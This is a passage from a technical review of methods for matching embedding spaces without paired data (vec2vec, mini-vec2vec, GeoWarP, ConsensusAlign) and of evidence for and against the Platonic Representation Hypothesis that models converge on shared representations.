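Even so, the search often failed. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) note that it can fail even when a suitable linear map exists, as it did in their test on English and Chinese sentences. They measured success by FOSCTTM, the "fraction of samples closer than the true match", which is the share of candidates that rank above an item's true partner, averaged over items. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Separate searches between five English and five Chinese sentence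 encoders averaged 0.277. Rotations fitted on true translations reached 0.0015, so the searches had missed maps that were almost perfect.

### Learning a translation with vec2vec

When two collections share no texts, their vectors cannot be paired by text. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, instead learns a translation, a function that takes one model's vector for a text and predicts the vector the other model would have given it. The method assumes that text models converge on a common structure.

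Each model gets an input adapter, a small neural network that maps its vectors into a shared space. A network common to both models processes the result, and an output adapter maps it into the space of either model. A vector can thus go from model A to model B, from B to A, or back to the model it came from. Call the translation from A to B *F* and the one from B to A *G*. Training combines four losses:

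- For the adversarial loss, other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to fool them. This happens both in the models' own spaces and in the shared space.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to a vector that goes through the shared space and back to its own model.
- The cycle loss is the average of ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖², plus the same quantity for the other direction. It penalises round trips that don't end where they began.
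- The distance-preserving loss penalises changes in the similarities between texts.

A wrong translation can do well on the first three losses. Suppose *F* scrambles the texts but produces a cloud that looks like model B's as a whole, and *G* reverses the scrambling. The discriminators then have nothing to detect, and every round trip is perfect. The fourth loss ties the translation to the geometry. When Jha and colleagues left it out, the share of texts translated correctly from the model GTE to GTR fell from 0.91 to 0.00. But it also fell to 0.00 when they left out the cycle loss or didn't tune the settings. Training is so unstable that some of these failures may be unrelated to the missing part.

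In the main experiment, each translator was trained on two disjoint sets of a million short passages, one for each model. It was then tested on 65,536 other texts in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the true partner was the nearest of the 8,192 candidates. The five models gave 20 directions of translation, and accuracy ranged from 82% to 100% across them.

Six of those directions connect models built on the same network, BERT. They tell us little, because the vectors are so similar that using them without any translation already finds the right partner at least 99% of the time. The useful evidence comes from the other 14 directions, which connect models built on different networks. For these, Jha and colleagues gave several optimal-transport methods, including Gromov-Wasserstein solvers, an easier task in which both clouds represented the same 8,192 texts. Even the best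 method matched almost no texts correctly. The true partner's average rank was between 2,664 and 3,888, compared with 4,096 for random guessing.

Average cosine similarity can hide a large difference in accuracy. From GTR to the model E5, vec2vec and the best transport method both reached an average cosine similarity of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right text 84% of the time and the transport method almost never did. This can happen when a model's vectors all point in similar directions, because a vector near their center has a high cosine similarity with every candidate.

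Results were much weaker on patient records, which are unlike the Wikipedia material used for training. Across the 14 directions, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of about 12%, still far above chance. On tweets, the share ranged from 53% to 100%, but among only 800 candidates.

The reported translators are also the best of several training runs. In a stability test, 14 of 15 runs between related models reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, but only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models did. Without true pairs, no one could pick the best run by its accuracy. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) averages over runs and reports a mean FOSCTTM of 0.41 for vec2vec on ten pairs of text models, which is close to chance. Vec2vec also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, accuracy from GTE to GTR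 dropped to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%.

For some pairs of models, translated vectors revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of company emails, so a leaked embedding database is a privacy risk even if the thief doesn't know which model produced the vectors.

### Starting from a few landmarks

Dar suspected that the translation was close to a rotation and could be found without adversarial training. His method, mini-vec2vec, avoids the huge assignment problem by first matching a few landmarks.

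The method centres both clouds, scales the vectors to length 1 and divides each cloud into 20 clusters. Matching the two sets of cluster centres is a quadratic assignment problem of size 20, small enough for a simple solver that swaps partners and keeps any improvement. The solver runs from 30 starts and keeps the best result. A single clustering may still produce a bad match, so the method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. Each text in either cloud then has 600 coordinates, its cosines with the matched centres, which mean roughly the same thing in both models.

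The method can now give each vector in model A a stand-in partner, the average of the 50 vectors in model B with the most similar coordinates. With the vectors of A as the rows of *X* and their stand-ins as the rows of *Y*, the rotation or reflection that best maps one onto the other has a simple formula, known as the orthogonal Procrustes solution:

$$W=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where } X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}\text{ is the singular value decomposition.}$$

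Applying *W* brings the clouds closer together, so the nearest neighbours in model B make better stand-ins, which give a better *W*. Dar repeats this 50 to 100 times, blending each new map with the previous one, and finishes with a correction based on 500 clusters.

The table compares the share of correct matches among 8,192 candidates for five directions. The last column is for vec2vec on patient records.

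| Direction | Best transport method | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | vec2vec, patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTE to GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over all 20 directions, mini-vec2vec scored between 0.96 and 1.00. It used about 26,000 texts per model and ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. Since a nearly rigid map can match these spaces, the transport methods probably failed because of their search, not because the spaces lack common geometry.

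The only failures Dar reports were between GTE and GTR. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution, and with 30 it still did, but less often. The failed runs still matched about 90% of texts correctly. But someone without true pairs to check against would have needed another way to notice that 20 clusters were too few for these two models.

### Matching kinds of image to words

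Images and text are harder to match because the two models never process the same kind of input. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with classes of objects. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many images of each class, averaged a language model's vectors over several phrases naming it, and looked for the pairing of the two lists that best preserved the distances between classes.

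Ten classes can be paired in 3.6 million ways, few enough to try them all. Most combinations of models beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The vision model DINOv2, which learned from images alone, reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same classes, with another. Because every pairing was tried, the remaining errors come from the geometry rather than the search.

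On a ten-class problem with a known best pairing, Schnaus and colleagues also compared solvers over 20 runs.

| Solver | Correct matches | Mismatch of distances | Runs that found the best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein with soft matching | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| FAQ, a fast approximate method | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| MPOpt, from computer vision | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
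| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Their own solver | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

FAQ removed most of the mismatch but still paired most of the classes incorrectly. So a pairing can fit the distances fairly well and be mostly wrong, and in this example only the best fit was reliable.

Their solver, which extends a method by Hahn and Grant, searches for good pairings and also computes a lower bound on the objective. It does this by solving many easy linear assignment problems and using them to shift part of the quadratic objective into a constant, which no pairing can score below. If the solver finds a pairing that scores exactly this constant, the pairing is optimal, so any wrong matches in it are not due to a poor search. However, the time per round grows as the fifth power of the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the solver proved its answers optimal for up to 40 classes, but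 at 100 a considerable gap remained between the bound and the best pairing it had found.

Accuracy on problems with more than ten classes was often high, but Schnaus and colleagues had selected classes whose distances agreed well between the two models, which requires knowing the true pairing. The high accuracy therefore shows that some large sets of concepts have a common geometry, but not that an arbitrary set can be matched. Without using any labels, they also grouped the CIFAR-10 images into clusters and matched the clusters to the class names. The resulting classifier labeled 27% to 51% of images correctly, depending on the models.

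### Matching individual images and captions

In October 2026, the Rosetta Stone paper moved from classes to single images and captions. Its method, GeoWarP, takes the landmark idea from mini-vec2vec, with 30 clusters and a stronger solver. It then looks for a rotation *W* and a pairing σ that together make the partners as similar as possible:

$$\max_{W,\sigma}\ \sum_i (x_iW)\cdot y_{\sigma(i)}.$$

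The Procrustes formula gives the best rotation for a fixed pairing, and solving a linear assignment problem gives the best pairing for a fixed rotation. GeoWarP alternates between these two steps on random batches of 10,000 images and 10,000 captions. Each step is exact for its batch, but the alternation can still end in a bad solution, so the result depends heavily on the starting point.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows why the starting point has to use finer structure than the mean and covariance, such as where the clusters lie. Suppose both clouds are whitened, meaning that they have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Rotating such a cloud changes neither its mean nor its covariance, so no statistic built from these two can reveal the right rotation. Effective rank and the participation ratio can't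 help either, because they equal the number of dimensions in both clouds. In an ideal case where the spaces differ only by a rotation, *k* true pairs in general position would be enough to determine it in *k* dimensions.

Schnaus and colleagues fitted GeoWarP on images from one half of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and captions from the other half, so no image had its own caption in the data. Over 21 combinations of seven vision and three language models, FOSCTTM averaged 0.154, against 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. A score of 0.154 means that about 6,200 of the 40,504 captions in the test set ranked above the right one. The match is therefore coarse and captures the type of scene better than its details. GeoWarP still worked when the images came from COCO and the captions from another collection, with an average FOSCTTM of 0.236.

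The choice of text model makes a large difference. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder to give nearby vectors to different descriptions of the same image, then ran GeoWarP between it and DINOv2, which gave a FOSCTTM of 0.018. With a network of the same size trained on the same texts to predict the next word, FOSCTTM averaged 0.287 and half of the runs failed. On a smaller collection, with about 15,000 images and the captions of 15,000 others, only encoders of the first kind did better than chance. The larger one ranked a correct caption first for 16% of test images, compared with 0.1% by chance. But a captioning system trained on image–text pairs wrote most of the training descriptions, so the encoder benefited indirectly from pairs even though the search used none.

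### Did the geometry differ, or did the search fail?

Yin and colleagues ran GeoWarP's search on the same kind of COCO data, with five random seeds for each of 21 combinations. Of the 105 searches, 68 failed, which they defined as a FOSCTTM above 0.05. Their remedy, ConsensusAlign, relies on pairs within each kind of data, which are always available because all the vision models can process the same images and all the text models the same texts. It concatenates the vectors from the seven vision models, compresses them to 768 coordinates, and does the same for the three text models. It then runs a single search to match the two pooled clouds, and uses the known pairs within each kind of data to extend the match to every individual model.

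None of the 105 cases failed after pooling. Pooling seems to cancel some peculiarities of individual models, since the pooled clouds had a CKA of 0.73 on true pairs, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single models. The table shows the average FOSCTTM for three kinds of data, along with the values for rotations fitted on true pairs.

| Data | Separate searches | Pooled search | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
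| COCO images and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Molecules and text | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.056 |
| Radiology images and text | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

On COCO, most of the loss came from the search. Yin and colleagues checked this by comparing the score the search is meant to maximise for the failed map and for the map obtained by pooling. The pooled map scored higher in 44 of the 48 failures that were better than chance. In those 44 cases the search had missed a better solution, so a longer or luckier search could have helped.

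In 15 of the 17 failures near chance, the search found a wrong map that fitted the two clouds better than the pooled map did. More computation can't fix these failures, because the wrong maps already score higher on the measure the search optimizes. For molecules and radiology, too, maps near chance scored higher than the ones fitted on true pairs. For molecules, one rotation does rank most partners well, but the geometry alone doesn't identify it. For radiology, even the rotation fitted on true pairs is poor, so the two spaces also differ in shape.

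A search can also fail because there are too few points. Pooled searches failed on two collections with at most 20,000 images before the split. When Yin and colleagues instead kept the rotation they had learned on COCO and refitted only the parts that use pairs within one kind of data, FOSCTTM on unseen pairs was 0.041 and 0.034, so the common geometry was present but the searches hadn't found it from the smaller samples.

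Given this range of causes, the poor record of Gromov-Wasserstein solvers on thousands of points is weak evidence about whether spaces share a shape. On COCO, a Gromov-Wasserstein start followed by GeoWarP-style refinement failed in 103 of 105 cases. On the pooled clouds, it failed in all 105, while another starting point always worked. mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP match distances between a few dozen cluster centres, which is a smaller version of the same problem, and this often succeeds. Dar thinks Gromov-Wasserstein might have worked as well on so few landmarks.

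### What a correct pairing adds to a summary

A recovered map that puts 98% of unseen texts next to their true partners shows that the models place the same inputs in corresponding positions, which no global descriptor can show. The map also lets a classifier or search index built for one model work with vectors from the other.

Two spaces can be matched almost perfectly without being isometric. Their distances, and the summaries computed from those distances, can differ a good deal. After mini-vec2vec's final step, the average cosine between a mapped text and its true partner was only 0.49 to 0.71, yet at least 96% of matches were correct. The true partner only has to be closer than the other candidates. If the 8,191 others were random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. Real texts are less scattered, but the margin is clearly still large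 enough.

Failure to recover the pairs is harder to interpret, since it can result from different shapes, a symmetric shape, too few points or a bad solver. Unequal summaries are easier to interpret because they rule out an isometry regardless of how well the solver works.

### How to check a pairing without true pairs

All the accuracies above come from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answers. In real use nobody knows them, and some natural checks are useless for telling whether a pairing is correct. Checking round trips doesn't help, because any one-to-one pairing, right or wrong, returns every point to its start when followed by its inverse, and so does any rotation. A high average cosine doesn't help either, as the comparison between vec2vec and optimal transport showed.

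The score that the search maximises is a better guide. Balestriero and LeCun found that the highest-scoring of five runs was also the best in all six cases they tried with their own text encoders on the smaller collection. But keeping the highest-scoring of four shorter runs lowered the failures on COCO only from 68 to 65, and in the cases near chance the wrong map scores higher than the right one.

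Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicts how well GeoWarP performs, accounting for 69% of the variance across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. But computing CKA requires true pairs, and they conclude that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

Yin and colleagues propose checking a map between one vision model and one text model against maps they fitted separately between other vision and text models. They average the similarity scores from these other maps for each image and text, derive a pairing from the averages, and measure the share of images that the map under test matches to the same text. They evaluated this check on 161 maps on COCO, of which 124 had failed, by comparing every failed map with every successful one. The successful map agreed more with the other models in 97.4% of these comparisons, while the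 search's own score was higher for the successful map in 87.3%.

On molecules and radiology, agreement stayed near its chance level, so this check correctly flagged those maps as unreliable. Choosing a threshold is difficult, however. One chosen on COCO separated good from bad maps between English and Chinese, but rejected 13 of 20 good maps on a mixture of three other image collections. The method also requires several models that can process the same inputs on each side, which someone holding a stolen database doesn't have. Models that share a bias could also agree on a wrong pairing.

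The best way to check the map is to test it on a few true pairs that the search didn't use. With five unrelated texts known in both spaces, a random map would place every text's true partner in the top tenth of candidates only about once in 100,000 tries. Five pairs are far too few for CKA, whose chance level is high when there are many more dimensions than inputs, but they are enough to detect a random map. Showing that the map matches individual texts and not just topics requires the partners to rank at or very near the top, preferably among candidates on the same subject.

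## Do unpaired summaries show that models are converging?

Geometry can recover missing pairs only if separately trained models arrange their inputs alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models increasingly do so as they grow. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks with different training goals, data and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at the same representation of it.

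Huh and colleagues support this with an idealised argument. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two vectors measures how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict:

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c.$$

If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and captions, so an image model and a text model would have the same table of dot products, up to the constant *c*. Real captions leave a lot out, so the argument can hold only approximately. They expect scale to help because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, and large networks tend to learn simple solutions.

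Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, where 1 is the maximum and chance is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. With CKA they saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality.

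Jha and colleagues base their translation method, vec2vec, on what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This version covers only models with the same modality and training objective, but adds that one can learn a translation between their spaces without any pairs. It does not cover model size. The five models in their main experiment have between 109 and 278 million parameters, so successful translation among them is evidence that they share structure, but not that larger models share more of it.

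### Families, sizes and widths

Rottach and colleagues used unpaired summaries to test the original hypothesis. Their 27 text embedding models clustered by family when compared by average UTS distance. The BGE, T5 and GTE families lay close together, and the Qwen and OpenAI models also formed clusters although their sizes differ. Models in the same size group (under 0.5 billion, 0.5 to 3 billion, or over 3 billion parameters) were more alike than models in different groups, and the largest models differed most from the smallest. The researchers conclude that architecture and training data shape the geometry more than scale does, and that this challenges the idea that models converge with scale.

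Models can cluster by family and still be converging. Suppose small models from different families are at distance 5, large models from different families are at distance 3, and members of one family are always at distance 1. The models cluster by family at every size, yet the families get closer as the models grow. Evidence of convergence must therefore show that large models from different families are closer together than small ones are. Showing that models of similar size resemble each other isn't enough, because this would also be true if signatures changed steadily with size without approaching anything.

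Width also complicates the comparison. These are the widths of some of the families, from the paper's list of models, which has 29 entries although the study included 27 models.

| Family | Vector widths |
|---|---|
| T5 (three models) | 768 |
| Mistral-based (three models) | 4,096 |
| BGE (three models) | 384, 768, 1,024 |
| GTE small, base and large | 384, 768, 1,024 |
| OpenAI (two models) | 1,536, 3,072 |
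| Qwen | 1,024 to 4,096 |

Grouping the models by parameter count is nearly the same as grouping them by width. Six of the seven listed models with more than 3 billion parameters have at least 2,560 dimensions, and all fifteen with fewer than 0.5 billion have at most 1,024.

Width alone might add to the distance between models. A cloud with a participation ratio of 100 has an IsoScore of 0.129 in a space of 768 dimensions and 0.024 in one of 4,096. UTS divides both scores by the largest observed IsoScore, 0.455, so the extra empty dimensions add 0.23 to the distance even though the points stay in the same positions relative to each other. Effective rank also tends to rise with width. Rottach and colleagues list both IsoScore and effective rank among the main properties behind the similarities between models.

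They controlled for width when they identified models from their signatures, but report no such control for the clustering. Width can't explain all of the clustering, since BGE and GTE each cover a range of widths and still cluster with the 768-dimensional T5 models. A cleaner test would compare pairs of equal width within and across families, but the collection has few such pairs within a family. At 768 dimensions there are eight models from six families, and only T5 has more than one, which leaves three pairs within a family to compare with 25 across families.

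Rottach and colleagues also computed CKA between the models and found a similar family pattern. This is better evidence that related models resemble each other, because CKA depends on where each model places each document and ignores empty dimensions. The resemblance may still reflect architecture more than anything the models learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

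### Correcting similarity scores for chance

A difference in width pushes the UTS signatures of narrow and wide models apart. In paired comparisons, greater width instead makes models look more alike, because it raises the CKA score expected by chance. Depth also inflates paired scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. That takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so the deeper pair has more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

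Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once with the row shuffles described earlier. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, keep the highest score over all pairs of layers, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of these chance maxima exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Bigr).$$

The correction can reverse a ranking. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26.

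They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

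After correction, most of the trend in the global measures disappears, but the trend in neighbour overlap remains. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close points showed no similarity, so the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods, but not vice versa.

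I think this shows that the earlier CKA evidence was poor more than it shows that global geometry isn't converging. The widest models had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, so a weak but real similarity was hard to tell from chance. Repeating the test with many more inputs would reduce this problem.

Neighbour overlap also depends on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap between image and text models falls as the dataset grows if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the same formula tests for much finer agreement in the larger dataset. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But some of the disagreement is real. Image and text models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same modality do, but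 they agree less on the order of items within a class.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) agrees with Gröger and colleagues on local measures but prefers one based on ranks, the information imbalance. This measures how highly an input's nearest neighbour in one model ranks among the input's neighbours in the other. The score is 0 if the representations are perfectly similar and 1 if they are unrelated.

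### Which points are related, and how far apart?

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and ignores their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole cloud but ignores distances. For each model, it builds the shortest network that connects all *n* inputs, then counts the links that both networks contain:

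$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

The networks of toy models A and B have the same link lengths (1, 2 and 4) but share no links, so their overlap is 0.

The test again used 204 pairs of vision and language models. After correction for chance, every pair overlapped significantly in both neighbours and network links, and both overlaps generally rose with the models' ability. The two overlaps had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

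However, the two measures overlap by construction. The shortest network always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two points, so at least half of the links are nearest-neighbour links. The others include the long links that connect clusters to each other, and an overlap computed on those alone would be a stronger test of global structure.

To bring distances back in, the paper keeps the same shared neighbours and links but gives each a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length. The lengths *D* are first divided by a typical large distance in each model:

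$$w=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\Bigr).$$

A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% and how much of the original overlap remains on average.

| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap left | Network overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

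At the setting where the figure drops below 6%, a 10% difference in distance already counts as a complete mismatch, so the low figure doesn't imply almost total disagreement. The neighbour figures are close to the 85%, 37% and 6% we would get if the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17. On that assumption, the distances agree to within about 12% for half of the shared neighbours. A 12% difference may still be substantial, because in high dimensions the near and far points of a cloud can be at fairly similar distances.

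The overlap has to fall as the weights become stricter, so its trend with model ability is more informative. As τ decreased, the overlap rose less and less with ability. This held for both vision and language models, and for both neighbours and network links. A similar pattern appeared between video and text models. Agreement on which inputs belong together thus grows more clearly with ability than agreement on distances does.

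The uniformity, spread, magnitude and homology statistics in UTS all depend on distances between points, but not on which input each point represents. UTS therefore measures the part of the geometry where paired studies find the weakest convergence and omits the part where they find the strongest.

### Close sentences and distant ones

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) seems to reverse the contrast between local and global agreement. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on the same sentences and found that the models agreed much better on the broad layout than on the distances between similar sentences. They took the rank correlation between two models' tables of distances, as in representational similarity analysis, but counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least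 one of the models. The correlation was about 0.10 when the neighbourhoods contained 0.5% of the sentences, about 0.31 when they contained 20%, and about 0.53 when all pairs counted.

Wu and Khosla point out that this is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' findings, because one study measures how much models agree and the other measures how agreement changes with ability. Global agreement can be higher than local agreement at every size while only local agreement grows. The studies also define local agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues count shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compare the order of the distances, which can differ between two models even if they have the same neighbours.

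Part of the gap may be statistical. Close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation more. Selecting pairs that are close in either model also includes many that are close in only one, which lowers the correlation further. Wu and Khosla constructed examples in which local agreement is higher than global agreement, so a gap in this direction isn't inevitable. But the difference between 0.10 and 0.53 probably exaggerates how much less the models agree on similar sentences.

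Their other tests show that a global score is hard to interpret. Agreement averaged 0.50 among sentences that paraphrase each other, about the same as the 0.48 among unrelated sentences, so the agreement doesn't come only from separating topics. But lists of invented words gave 0.31, so some of it must come from something other than meaning, perhaps length or spelling.

### Can models translate well and still have different summaries?

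Translation between T5 and BERT-based models finds the right partner for nearly every text, even though UTS separates models by family. Two spaces can have very different signatures and still be easy to translate. For example, a cloud of vectors of length 1 might have a mean cosine similarity of 0.10. Multiplying every vector by √½ and then appending the same extra coordinate, √½, to each keeps their length at 1 but changes each cosine *s* to (1 + *s*)/2, which raises the mean similarity to 0.55.

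The order of the similarities hasn't changed, so every input keeps its neighbours and the shortest network keeps its links. CKA between the old and new clouds is 1. We can recover the old cloud by dropping the additional coordinate and multiplying by √2. But three of the UTS descriptors change a lot. The uniformity and spread values come from the approximations given earlier for clouds whose points are mostly about the same distance apart.

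| Descriptor | Old cloud | New cloud | Added to the UTS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Uniformity | −3.6 | −1.8 | 0.46 |
| Spread | 2.46 | 1.57 | 0.33 |

One harmless change adds about 1.2 to the distance, not counting its effect on the lifetimes. Differences in density or effective rank between two families are therefore not evidence against shared neighbourhoods or the strong hypothesis. Toy models A and B show that equal signatures would not have confirmed either hypothesis.

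The conflict is also smaller than it looks. All five models in the main translation experiment have 768 dimensions, and two of them, GTR and GTE, belong to families that UTS places close together. Translation between a 384-dimensional BGE model and a 4,096-dimensional Mistral-based one would be a harder test. If it worked equally well, that would be direct evidence that spaces with very different summaries can share content.

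### The best reply for convergence

Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that offsets and scales are accidents of training, and that a fair comparison should remove them. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, take this approach with 44 vision and language models. They reduce each pair of models to the same number of dimensions, equalise the variance in every direction, and fit one rotation on true pairs. They then test whether the direction from one input to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", is the same in both models:

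$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\ b_i-b_j).$$

The table gives the averages for individual samples and for concepts, where each concept is represented by the average of its members. The last column compares the positions of the concepts instead of the directions between them.

| Models compared | Directions, concepts | Directions, samples | Positions, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
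| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Vision and language | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The agreement in direction is near zero for networks with random weights, so architecture alone does not make models similar, at least by this measure.

Position and direction scores differ mainly because position scores include each model's average vector, which cancels when we subtract one input from another. If both clouds were centred, the models would agree about equally well on positions and directions, on average, because taking differences doubles both the expected dot product and the expected squared length. The reply still stands, since it only requires models to agree once we remove arbitrary offsets and scales. But these figures measure how much models agree, so on their own they don't show that agreement grows with model size.

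Balestriero and LeCun give a reason to expect encoders to agree. Many encoders learn from positive pairs, which are inputs that should get nearby vectors, such as two captions of one photograph. If the positive pairs of an image encoder and a text encoder link the same scenes in the same proportions, and every image or caption identifies its scene, the two encoders are solving the same problem in different coordinates. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the encoders' solutions then agree up to a rotation, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from rotations. Real captions don't identify a scene completely, so the paper also bounds how far the solutions can differ when the two encoders' positive pairs don't match.

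Their experiments support a common representation but weaken the case that scale causes it. On the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to give nearby vectors to descriptions of the same image, had a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with the vision model DINOv2. The best ordinary language model tested, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. On the same texts, an encoder trained on matching descriptions needed 21.6 million samples to reach about 0.11, while one trained to predict the next word needed 900 million. The choice of training pairs can thus matter more than a several-hundredfold difference in size. This fits the conclusion of Rottach and colleagues that training shapes geometry more than scale does, though their clustering could not establish it.
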